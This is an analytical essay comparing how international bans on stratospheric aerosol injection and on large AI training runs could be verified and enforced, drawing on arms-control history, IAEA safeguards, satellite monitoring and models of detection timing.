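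For SAI, a treaty clause against interference and concealment would mainly protect satellites from jamming and similar attacks, since nobody can hide the stratosphere from view. For AI, the exception for existing construction practices would be a serious loophole. Companies already keep their chips in closed buildings, so a state that did the same would not violate the clause. Negotiators would have to prohibit specific methods of concealment, such as putting data centers underground or pumping their heat into a lake.

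Satellites could not verify one of the limits that negotiators considered in 1969, a ban on testing missiles that carry several warheads. Such a missile releases several objects in space, but so did American spy satellites, which dropped their film to Earth in capsules. Colonel Lew Allen, who worked on the satellite program, compared the time and place of release and the objects' weight, drag and propulsion. He found nothing that distinguished warheads from film capsules well enough for a verifiable ban. Inspectors would have much the same difficulty with AI chips.

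Secrecy also made it hard for officials to explain in public how they would catch a violation. *Declassifying the “Fact of” Satellite Reconnaissance* (Richelson 2007) recounts that the United States did not officially admit that it had photographic spy satellites until October 1, 1978, when President Carter wanted to convince the public that the government could verify the next treaty. In 1969, NASA's administrator had suggested building a separate, open satellite system only for verification, whose pictures could support an accusation without exposing the secret satellites, but the government turned the idea down.

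### When watching from outside is enough

In Coe and Vaynman (2019), *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, two political scientists model a state that has promised not to arm but could try to do so in secret. Each attempt costs the state k and succeeds with probability λ. If the attempt fails, the other side detects it with probability τ. If it succeeds, the state reveals its new strength to gain leverage. Either way, the other side then withdraws the benefits of the agreement. If future gains and losses count as much as present ones, the state will comply when

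[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here S is the largest reward the agreement can offer for compliance, and G is the gain from arming successfully. Suppose S is 10, G is 60, k is 1 and λ is 10%. The right side is then 5, and to deter cheating, the other party has to detect at least 44% of failed attempts to arm. If λ alone rises to 15%, it has to detect at least 76%. Monitoring therefore has to be better when a violator can succeed quickly or gain a lot.

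Sometimes a state's own satellites and spies are enough to verify an agreement. The great powers limited large warships between the world wars without any inspections, because shipyards built battleships in the open over several years. They failed to limit armies and air forces, partly because a factory that made civilian aircraft could soon make bombers. Coe and Vaynman also attribute the success of the 1972 agreements, after similar talks had failed in 1964, to the arrival of satellites.

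A ban on large-scale stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI) resembles the limits on battleships because the activity is slow and visible, and a year of cheating would bring only a little cooling that soon fades. States could probably verify such a ban with national technical means alone, at least if they only needed to detect the cooling and not identify who was responsible.

A very large data center also takes years to build in the open, so satellites might be enough to verify a ban on building one. Verifying a limit on training takes more than satellites, because the owner of an existing data center, like the owner of the aircraft factory, can switch from permitted to forbidden work at once. The gain from cheating may also be large and lasting, since the violator keeps the model.

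### Who monitors the stratosphere

National technical means for monitoring SAI are mostly civilian and mostly American. NASA or NOAA was a sponsor of 12 of the 15 spacecraft on a 2010 list of those with aerosol or related sensors. NASA, NOAA and the European Space Agency publish their satellite data, so any state with the necessary experts can analyze them.

| Instrument | Operator | Use to a verifier | Outlook |
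|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE III on the International Space Station | NASA | Aerosol at each height, by solar occultation | Uncertain after 2030 |
| OMPS Limb Profiler | NASA and NOAA | Aerosol at each height, from scattered sunlight, with denser coverage than SAGE III | Should continue on later satellites |
| TROPOMI | European Space Agency | Maps of SO2 | Operating |
| Microwave Limb Sounder on the Aura satellite | NASA | Water vapor and gases that show how air moves | Due to end by mid-2026 |
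| ACE-FTS on the SCISAT-1 satellite | Canadian Space Agency | Many of the same gases | Far beyond its design life |
| Aerosol balloons | NOAA and foreign partners | Particle counts along the balloon's path | Depends on NOAA's budget |
| WB-57 aircraft | NASA | Carries instruments into a suspicious plume | Three aircraft at one base |

*The Imminent Data Desert*, by Salawitch, Smith and colleagues, is the main source for the satellites' outlook. Its title refers to the coming loss of the Microwave Limb Sounder and ACE-FTS. No confirmed mission will replace these instruments' daily, nearly global measurements of chlorine compounds and of gases such as nitrous oxide, which scientists use to trace the movement of stratospheric air. *Three NASA satellites are dying* (Harvey, 2025) likewise reports that NASA has no plans to replace some instruments on its aging satellites.

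This loss would weaken verification of a ban less than the paper's title suggests. Salawitch and colleagues expect SAGE III and the OMPS series to keep measuring aerosol, the main evidence of SAI. Verifiers would lose measurements that could help them trace an aerosol layer to its source, as well as evidence of its effect on ozone. A Canadian mission called HAWC, planned for 2030, should restore some of the water vapor measurements.

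Even a short gap in aerosol measurements would be serious, because verifiers need a long record to know what is normal. The stratosphere has been unusual lately. Since 2019, Salawitch and colleagues have found readings for water vapor, ozone and other gases at least four standard deviations from the average, many of them linked to eruptions and fires that also added aerosol. If readings followed a bell curve, only about one in 16,000 would be so extreme. Reflective's *Securing continuity in climate monitoring* proposes regular reviews to predict gaps in the record, with extra balloon launches and research flights to fill them. That would help, though a few balloons cannot match a satellite's coverage.

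### The American early-warning effort

In 2010, engineers at the Aerospace Corporation, an American nonprofit that advises the government on space systems, studied whether satellites could deter a state or company from developing SAI on its own (Smith, Wickman and colleagues, *Feasibility of Space-Based Monitoring for Governance of Solar Radiation Management Activities*). They considered full-scale injection easy to detect but thought diplomacy would come too late by then. They therefore wanted to detect the first tests, in which a fighter-sized aircraft might release 1 to 10 tonnes.

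The cloud from such a test would be a few kilometers across and detectable for only a few hours. To detect it, satellites would have to observe the whole Earth every few hours and distinguish features 1 km across. The best sensor of the time for such thin layers, a laser on the CALIPSO satellite, measured a strip 100 m wide and took 16 days to pass over the same place again. A large constellation could return sooner, but Smith, Wickman and colleagues judged that its huge cost would outweigh the benefit. They recommended combining satellites with instruments on the ground and elsewhere, as states do to detect nuclear tests.

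Congress began funding a much cheaper program in 2020. Its balloons carry a 2.7 kg device that draws in air and uses a laser to count and size the particles. They rise to about 27 km and come back down in three and a half hours, and staff retrieve most of the devices, which cost about $15,000 each. In late 2024, according to a New York Times article that NOAA partly reproduced, researchers were launching a balloon from Boulder, Colorado, every few weeks. They launched less often from Alaska, Hawaii, New Zealand, Antarctica and the French island of Réunion, and had just added Suriname.

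Under the plan, balloons would give the first warning, a NASA aircraft would carry more sensitive instruments to the plume, and an algorithm from Sandia National Laboratories would estimate where the plume came from. NOAA estimated that the flights would cost $1 million to $1.5 million per investigation, more than the program's annual budget. The scientists wanted three to five years of regular balloon launches from seven sites to be confident they could recognize an unusual increase. Even if all seven sites had started in early 2025, the scientists would not have enough data until between 2028 and 2030.

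The program's status in 2026 is unclear. NOAA's *Earth's Radiation Budget* page lists detecting human-caused aerosol injections among the program's goals, but the laboratory that runs it belongs to a research office the Trump administration wants to close. The budget request for fiscal year 2027 again proposed eliminating the office and, in effect, all of NOAA's research laboratories, according to Hill Heat's *A Review of the President's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026). Congress kept the office in 2026. The House report on the 2027 budget would also keep it, with 2% less funding, and would tell NOAA not to close any of its laboratories (Congressional Research Service, *National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) FY2027 Budget Request and Appropriations*).

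The uncertainty has already done some harm. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Trump Administration Threatens NOAA—Again—as Extreme Weather Looms*, in March 2026 the government allowed a month-long lapse in a grant that pays scientists at NOAA's partner institute in Boulder, including some who run aerosol networks. Reflective's *Ensuring Continuity for Atmospheric Research* describes grants to current and former researchers at the Boulder laboratory. One former employee, who had built and maintained a unique instrument for measuring stratospheric chemistry, is using the support to pass on what he knows to colleagues. Another researcher is studying how to detect large-scale solar geoengineering. The early-warning effort therefore seems to have survived as a research project, but one too fragile to depend on for warnings.

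In Climate Solutions News' *Losing Sight of the Sky*, Kelly Wanser, whose nonprofit SilverLining helped persuade Congress to fund the program, compares NOAA to an atomic clock because scientists in other countries rely on its standards and calibration. NOAA also keeps the public register of US weather modification, including solar geoengineering. In *Weather Modification* (2026), GAO, Congress's auditing agency, calls on NOAA to strengthen its oversight so that the register's information is reliable.

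### The nuclear test ban as a model for shared monitoring

States could reduce their dependence on one country's budget by owning the instruments jointly. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 provides for such a network, with 337 facilities: 170 seismic stations, 60 stations that detect very low-pitched sound in the air, 11 that detect sound under water, 80 that sample the air for radioactive particles, and 16 laboratories. More than 300 are working, although the treaty has not entered into force because several states, including the United States and China, have not ratified it.

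The stations send their data to a center in Vienna, which passes the data and its own analysis on to the member states. Each government decides for itself whether an event was a nuclear test. States without seismologists receive an expert analysis, and any state that distrusts it can check the raw data. The network detected all six nuclear tests that North Korea has announced.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) reports that members will also be able to request an on-site inspection of an area of up to 1,000 km² if the treaty enters into force. Inspectors would then use the network's data to decide where to look.

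A similar network for SAI could combine balloon stations, ground-based lasers and satellite data. NOAA's program already works a little like this, since its foreign partners launch the balloons and NOAA publishes the results. Yahav and colleagues propose a shared public database, because without independent data states would have to rely on operators' own reports. The network would not need to be fast, because an SAI operator has to keep injecting for years, whereas an underground explosion is over in an instant.

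Shared monitoring could be cheap. The nuclear test-ban organization spends more than $100 million a year, over a hundred times the budget of NOAA's balloon program. Even a much smaller shared fund could support dozens of balloon launch sites, and no single government could close them all.

States could not build a shared network of monitoring stations to detect AI training. Shock waves from nuclear tests and aerosols from solar geoengineering cross borders, but a chip's computation leaves no trace that a station in another country could record. States could share satellite images and a chip registry, but they would need access to the data centers to learn much more.

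### Remote, access-dependent and hardware-dependent methods

Wasil and colleagues group ten methods of verifying an AI agreement by whose cooperation each requires. The table shows what the methods in each group can do and how a violator might evade them.

| Group | Methods | Main tasks | Ways to evade them |
|---|---|---|---|
| National technical means | Remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data, financial intelligence | Finding large undeclared data centers and chip factories; noticing suspicious purchases | Underground sites, shell companies, older or domestic chips |
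| Access-dependent | Inspections of data centers, chip factories and AI developers | Counting declared chips, checking production, reviewing code and records | Hidden hardware, false logs, using an organization not registered as a developer |
| Hardware-dependent | Chip location tracking, chip-based reporting | Following chips after their sale; reporting forbidden uses | Altered chips, false locations, advanced distributed training |

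Their first group is broader than national technical means in treaty law. The ABM Treaty protected satellites and similar sensors from interference, but no government would promise not to interfere with whistleblowers who reveal its secrets. Of the five remote methods, a treaty could realistically protect only remote sensing and perhaps some energy monitoring. The others would depend on ordinary intelligence work and, for whistleblowers, on rewards and safe ways to report. In the United States, three whistleblowers received $83 million for revealing that the bank Merrill Lynch had misused customers' money, but an employee of a secret data center in an authoritarian state would take a much greater risk.

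Wasil and colleagues acknowledge that the remote methods are poor at detecting forbidden software. Estimating a facility's computing from its energy use also now looks less reliable than they suggested, because later experiments found that an owner can vary the energy needed per operation.

Inspectors can verify more than satellites can, but only while the host country allows it. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, gave each side 18 inspections a year. Russia suspended its part in the treaty's transparency process in 2023, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*, but satellites continued to pass overhead.

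Inspections depend on hardware as well as access. Visits alone cannot show what a data center has been computing, so Wasil and colleagues expect inspectors to need chips that keep activity logs.

As a precedent for chip-based reporting, Wasil and colleagues cite graphics chips that Nvidia designed to slow down when they detected that someone was using them to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum. The precedent is not encouraging. In 2021 Nvidia released a driver that accidentally removed the restriction from one model, and by 2022 miners, who had far fewer resources than a state would, had software that bypassed it completely.

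### Why inspections can threaten security

If remote monitoring is too weak to deter cheating, the suspected state can let inspectors in, which raises τ in Coe and Vaynman's model. But inspectors may also learn things that would help their own government in a war or an arms race. If they learn too much, their government may do better by breaking the agreement and exploiting the information. An agreement with inspections is therefore possible only if

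lowest τ that deters cheating ≤ highest τ that the inspected state can safely allow

In the model, if the danger on the right-hand side were zero, states could always reach an agreement, however strong the temptation to cheat, because they could keep adding inspectors.

Iraq in the 1990s shows how the security risks of inspections can defeat them even when a state is hiding no weapons. Iraq had suspended its programs for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it kept inspectors away from presidential palaces and from the security office that protected Saddam Hussein. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, which contributed to the 2003 invasion.

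A state may also want to hide weakness. In the early 1930s the British Admiralty opposed inspections because they would have revealed how far its stocks of war material had run down.

Coe and Vaynman support their theory with cases from three periods, chosen for variety. The cases show that the trade-off can prevent an agreement, but not how often it does. Domestic politics also matters. In her 2026 book, Vaynman argues that uncertainty about political change in a rival state, such as a new leader, can lead governments to risk an agreement with intensive verification even when they expect deception.

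Limits on AI training are hard to verify in data centers because training looks like permitted work. Inspections could also expose a company's most valuable models, customers' data and secret government work, which may be in the same buildings.

*The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* (Shah and Feldman, 2026) shows how useful physical access would be to a spy. It focuses on American and Chinese companies that rent space in the same building, an arrangement found in more than 90% of public data centers. A tenant or technician who visits regularly could plant a listening device or replace a part with one that sends data elsewhere. A foreign inspector who opened server racks to count chips would have some of the same opportunities.

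The leading AI power would worry most about the theft of its models. A state that was behind might share the Admiralty's fear, because an exact count of its chips would show rivals how far behind it was.

The trade-off is milder for commercial data centers in open societies, where fewer state secrets are at stake. Negotiators could therefore inspect commercial sites and leave military ones alone. Coe and Vaynman point out that the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran similarly provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not military bases. Exempting military sites would be riskier in an AI agreement, because a military data center that already has its chips needs nothing more from the commercial ones, while a military base making a nuclear weapon would normally need uranium or plutonium from the monitored plants. The exemption would be safe only if a registry had kept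 the military data center's stock of chips small.

Monitoring stratospheric aerosol injection mostly avoids the trade-off between verification and military secrecy, because satellites can measure particles over the ocean without revealing anything about a country's military. That trade-off would return if verifiers wanted to enter airbases to look for small experiments.

### Verification hardware that reveals little else

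Supporters of AI verification reply that inspectors need not see everything. They can point to the 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range land-based missiles. In the early 1980s the United States demanded inspections anywhere at any time, until it realized that Soviet inspectors would have the same right in American factories. The two sides later agreed on limited visits and a sensor at one missile factory. The sensor showed whether a missile leaving the factory was a banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted ones.

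The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes possible equivalents for AI, such as tamper-detecting power meters and future chips that confirm compliance while keeping the model and data secret. If such devices worked, they would make violations easier to detect while revealing little else, which would largely remove the trade-off between verification and secrecy.

Experts disagree widely about whether the devices will work. According to the board, some estimate that producing them at scale would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, while others think it is impossible. Both sides would also have to trust the devices. Coe and Vaynman raise a similar problem with neutral inspectors, who can reduce the trade-off only if both sides trust them to be impartial and to keep out spies.

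Verification hardware can monitor only the sites where it is installed. The missile sensor had the same limitation, and American officials accepted that the Soviet Union could hide some violations. A few hidden missiles would hardly have changed the balance between two enormous arsenals, but one hidden data center might matter much more if it could train a dangerous model. The hardware is therefore a strong answer for declared data centers, but inspectors would still need to search for undeclared ones, and searching a suspect military site would still expose its secrets.

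### States without satellites or spies

Most countries have no reconnaissance satellites and little foreign intelligence. For an SAI ban, they would need to place a modest amount of trust in NASA, NOAA and the European agencies to keep their instruments working and publish honest data. Anyone can cite measurements from these civilian satellites in an accusation, so they serve much the same purpose as the open system that NASA proposed in 1969.

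If the United States ran a secret program, it could withhold data collected by SAGE III and its other instruments, but not data collected by Europe's TROPOMI or a ground-based laser in India. A small state could host a balloon station or buy its own instruments for a few tens of thousands of dollars, but it would still need a larger state's help to find out who was responsible.

An AI agreement would require much more trust than a solar geoengineering ban. Small states can buy commercial satellite images, and independent groups can analyze them. Wasil and colleagues mention the Open Nuclear Network, which used such images to reveal new tunneling at China's nuclear test site. But evidence about a hidden data center is likely to come from informants or intercepted messages. A government with such evidence may keep it secret to protect the source.

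When a state shares conclusions from its own monitoring, other states cannot easily check them. According to Coe and Vaynman, American intelligence agencies relied almost entirely on presumption when they concluded in 2002 that Iraq was still pursuing banned weapons.

Rivalry between the United States and China offers small states some protection, since each would be eager to expose the other's violations. It would not help if the two governments decided to tolerate them. Small states would therefore have good reason to insist on an international inspectorate that employed their citizens too, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does.

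## How much time detection leaves for a response

An inspectorate also has to decide how often to inspect. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) bases this on how quickly a state could turn diverted nuclear material into a bomb. "Timely detection" means discovering the diversion before the state can finish the bomb.

### Timely detection in nuclear safeguards

The IAEA starts from a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material that might be enough for one nuclear explosive (8 kg for plutonium). It then estimates the conversion time, or how long a state would need to turn the material into finished metal components. Under an IAEA rule quoted in the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, detection times should roughly match conversion times. The table compares conversion times with the goals the IAEA has set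 for states it has not cleared of undeclared nuclear activities.

| Material | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | One month |
| The same materials in unused compounds or mixtures | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 3–12 months | One year |

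For metal, the detection deadline is looser than the rule suggests. A state could finish the weapon's components about three weeks before that deadline, although it would still have to assemble them. Even this well-established system does not guarantee timely detection on the fastest route to a bomb.

Conversion times are short because the IAEA assumes that the state has prepared in advance. It has built the necessary facilities, tested the process with substitute materials and made all the non-nuclear parts. The same assumption is useful for comparing SAI with AI training. A prepared SAI operator has a fleet ready to fly, and a prepared AI developer has a full data center and working code. Detection then comes in time if

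time to detect + time to decide and act < time until the result is hard to undo

### From the first injection to noticeable cooling

CFG estimates that preparing a fleet for large-scale injection would take 10 to 20 years. But existing jets could start a smaller program near the poles sooner.

Even with a fleet ready, the aerosol layer takes time to build up. In the simulation by Lange and colleagues, it leveled off after two years. If the droplets stay in the stratosphere for a year on average, an operator who injected 5 Tg S per year would have about 1.1 Tg there after three months, slightly more than a program injecting 1 Tg per year would ever accumulate. Solar occultation should therefore detect the larger program within three or four months, allowing for the time the gas takes to form droplets. By then the planet would have cooled by less than 0.1°C.

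An operator who expanded slowly could go unnoticed for longer. If a program started at 0.1 Tg S per year and grew by the same amount every year, solar occultation might miss it for almost a decade, until it reached 1 Tg per year, the smallest size tested. Detection would come very late by nuclear standards, but the program would have cooled the planet by at most 0.1 to 0.25°C.

The operator would have to keep injecting aerosol to maintain any cooling. Parker and Irvine (2018) calculate in *The Risk of Termination Shock From Solar Geoengineering* that 92% of the aerosol would remain a month after injections stopped, and that it would take more than eight months to fall below half. Yahav and colleagues expect the aerosol to stop masking warming within one to three years. Temperatures would respond more slowly. About a quarter of the eventual warming would occur in the first year after a sudden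 change in forcing, and half within a decade.

Late detection of SAI is still useful because stopping the flights removes the cause of the cooling. Stopping them would not make up for damage already done, such as a harvest lost to altered rainfall. Because the layer decays slowly, a state that claimed its injections were below the legal limit could suspend them for a month while inspectors checked, and lose only 8% of the layer.

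### Stopping a program that has run for years

Stopping a program abruptly becomes dangerous once it is masking a lot of warming. Parker and Irvine define "termination shock" as a rapid and substantial rise in global temperature after injections stop. It happens only if the cooling effect was large, the halt is sudden, and injections stay stopped long enough for temperatures to rise.

Nobody has an agreed definition of "substantial". Parker and Irvine use an earlier suggestion of 0.2°C of extra warming per decade, which is about the peak rate of warming in an optimistic emissions scenario. Since half of the response comes within a decade, an operator could stop at once without exceeding that rate if the program's cooling was no more than

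0.2°C ÷ 0.5 = 0.4°C

This much cooling would take roughly 1.6 to 3.2 Tg S per year. The slowly growing program would need 16 to 32 years to reach that rate. Other states would therefore have at least six years after the program reached 1 Tg per year to make the operator stop safely.

Beyond that point, they would have to accept a gradual phase-out. At 0.2°C per decade, removing 1°C of cooling would take 50 years, so enforcing the ban would mean allowing sulfur injections to continue throughout that time. Stopping abruptly could be very harmful. SRM360's *What is termination shock* cites a study in which species would have to migrate almost three times faster after an abrupt halt than under moderate warming to stay in a suitable habitat. A violator could use this danger as leverage against anyone who demanded an immediate stop.

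Such a situation would more likely arise because states knew about the program and failed to act than because monitoring was poor. A program of that size would have been detectable for years.

Parker and Irvine also think termination shock is less likely than many commentators assume. If injections resumed within a few months, temperatures would hardly have risen, so spare aircraft or another country's fleet could prevent the shock. Under a ban, however, fleets kept in reserve for that purpose would also make it easier to start a new illegal program.

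### From an empty site to a finished model

Outsiders get some warning of new data centers. The largest go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Epoch AI assumes that fitting out the interior, installing the racks and connecting the network takes another 150 days after a building's roof is finished.

But a developer in a hurry can build much faster. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* notes that xAI reportedly built its first Colossus cluster in 122 days, after hearing that it would take two years. States that needed six months to agree on a response would have been too late to stop the cluster from opening.

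An existing data center gives no such warning. The length of the training run is then the equivalent of the conversion time, and it depends on the limit and the number of chips. Ten thousand H100s could exceed the strictest proposed limit, 10^24 FLOP, in less than three days. The largest site that Epoch AI forecast for 2026, with 1.4 million H100-equivalents, could reach the loosest limit, 10^27 FLOP, in about three weeks. The IAEA expects a state to need about as long to turn plutonium compounds into weapon components. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* considers slower projects that occupy thousands of chips for several months, which would give inspectors about as much time as they have with plutonium in irradiated fuel.

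Annual or even monthly inspections would miss many training runs. A power meter like the one Kimpson and colleagues simulated could flag one within a day, but only at a declared site where inspectors had installed a meter.

### What remains after a training run

A finished model with a trillion weights takes up about two terabytes. Over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, the developer could send a copy elsewhere in

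2 × 10^12 bytes × 8 bits per byte ÷ 10^10 bits per second = 1,600 seconds

or about 27 minutes. After that, closing or even destroying the data center would not get rid of the model. The file does not decay like a layer of droplets, and its owner can keep it on a drive in a safe. Inspectors could watch the owner delete a copy but could not establish that it was the last one.

If everyone else complied with a ban, a violator's secretly trained model could remain the most capable in the world for years, because no rivals would be building better ones. In open competition, such a model would soon lose much of its value.

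Inspectors would have more time if they controlled the data center's connections to the outside. The network device designed by Cankaya and colleagues could increase the time needed to leak a model from minutes to months. Inspectors who discovered the run a month after it ended might still be able to keep the model inside, unless someone had already carried it out on a drive.

The table sets the two timelines side by side.

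| Stage | SAI: duration | SAI: signals | AI training: duration | AI training: signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | 10–20 years for a large fleet; a few years for a small program with existing jets | Aircraft development, test flights, modified jets | About four months to several years for a large new site; none for an existing one | Cleared land, buildings, cooling equipment, permits |
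| Installation | Part of preparing the fleet | Tanks and nozzles on aircraft | About 150 days after the roof is finished, sometimes less | Chip deliveries, new power connections |
| Start of the banned activity | First injections, which have to continue for years | Flights, SO2 plumes | A run of hours to months | Power use and its rhythm, where inspectors have meters |
| Full effect | About two years for the layer; a decade or more for temperature | Dimming of sunlight | The model is ready when the run ends | Possibly none |
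| After a shutdown | The layer's effect ends within one to three years | A thinning layer | The model lasts as long as anyone keeps a copy | Chips running the model, if there are many |

### Why late detection of a training run may still help

A violator needs chips to run a model as well as to train it. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so a model with a trillion weights at two bytes each would fill 25 H100s. Scher and colleagues would allow only 16 outside monitored facilities. The coalition they propose would also check whether chips were running existing models or training new ones, so a violator who wanted to run thousands of copies would again have to hide a large data center.

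This gives inspectors a second chance, but only against large-scale use. If the violator compressed the model to one byte per weight, a single copy would fit on 13 H100s. One copy could not do the work of a whole research institute, but it might help someone develop a biological weapon, one of the risks Scher and colleagues list.

A training run above the limit also does not necessarily produce a dangerous model. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which anyone can download, took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, five times the limit in the draft. The limit is deliberately low, so inspectors who discover one violation too late to prevent it might still have time to stop a second, more dangerous one.

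The IAEA's significant quantity is a cautious figure too, but the physics of nuclear weapons supports it. No comparable calculation exists for AI, so nobody can say how much time would separate the first illegal training run from a dangerous one. Better algorithms would also shorten that time.

The early warning from construction is the most useful of these counterarguments if the agreement lets states act on it. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, an unmonitored cluster above the 16-chip limit is a violation even before it runs any computation. But the proposed Non-Use Agreement on solar geoengineering does not ban high-altitude aircraft, so states that noticed a suspicious fleet would have to prove what it was for or wait for the first injection. This would waste some of the much longer warning.

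### How the response window can shrink during a pause

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in AI development between a leading country and a follower six months behind. If the leader stops and the follower secretly continues, the follower needs 12 months to catch up. It takes longer than six months because the follower initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader's ideas, and fewer of these are left to use as the gap closes.

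Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, doubling their computing power every six months, so a follower that breaks the agreement later can catch up faster. Its catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 after a year and 5.7 after two. An inspectorate that always took ten months to detect a violation would detect one that began at the start of the pause before the follower caught up, but would be too late for one that began a year in.

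A shorter window requires more intensive monitoring. In Gan's main example, deterring the follower requires monitoring that would uncover an ongoing violation at an average rate of

0.383 ÷ response window in months

findings per month. This rate is 0.032 for a window of 12 months and 0.067 for one of 5.7 months. The countries gain enough from the agreement to pay for a rate of up to 0.056, so after 18.9 months the necessary monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to them. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last 31.8 months.

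These figures are illustrative because Gan assumes how much the countries value survival and control of AI. Catching up also might not give a cheater a decisive advantage. In the same model, a follower that cheats from the start of a 36-month pause passes the level at which the leader paused, but the leader restarts on schedule and is still the first to build AI that surpasses top human experts.

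The general mechanism is more convincing than the dates. If chips accumulate during a pause, a violator can do more computation in a given time, so detection has to become faster. Limits on chip production would slow this, and two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed include them. A larger fleet would likewise let an SAI operator inject more sulfur each month, but the oceans would still take years to cool.

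In Gan's model, the leader responds to a violation by resuming its own AI development. This can restore its position relative to the follower, but it also ends the pause. With the example's probabilities, the risk of catastrophe rises from 20% when one country advances to 40% when both do. Stopping an SAI operator's flights, by contrast, would restore compliance with the ban.

### Responses that are fast enough

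Koopmanschap and Barten don't say what should follow detection. Scher and colleagues mention sanctions, visa bans and, if necessary, disrupting a dangerous project. Sanctions can take years to change a government's behavior. That might be soon enough to stop an SAI program before it masked much warming, but a training run could be over before governments had agreed on the sanctions.

At a monitored data center, inspectors could cut the power within minutes. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action, so that nobody can abuse this control. The safeguard is sensible, but a rival government could delay its approval until the training run had finished. Negotiators could reduce that risk by agreeing in advance to automatic temporary shutdowns, which the parties would review afterward.

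An agreement limiting AI training could also make obstruction itself a violation, an option that *Verifying International Agreements on AI* raises. The shutdown could then begin if an owner disconnected a power meter or turned inspectors away, even without proof of what the chips were computing.
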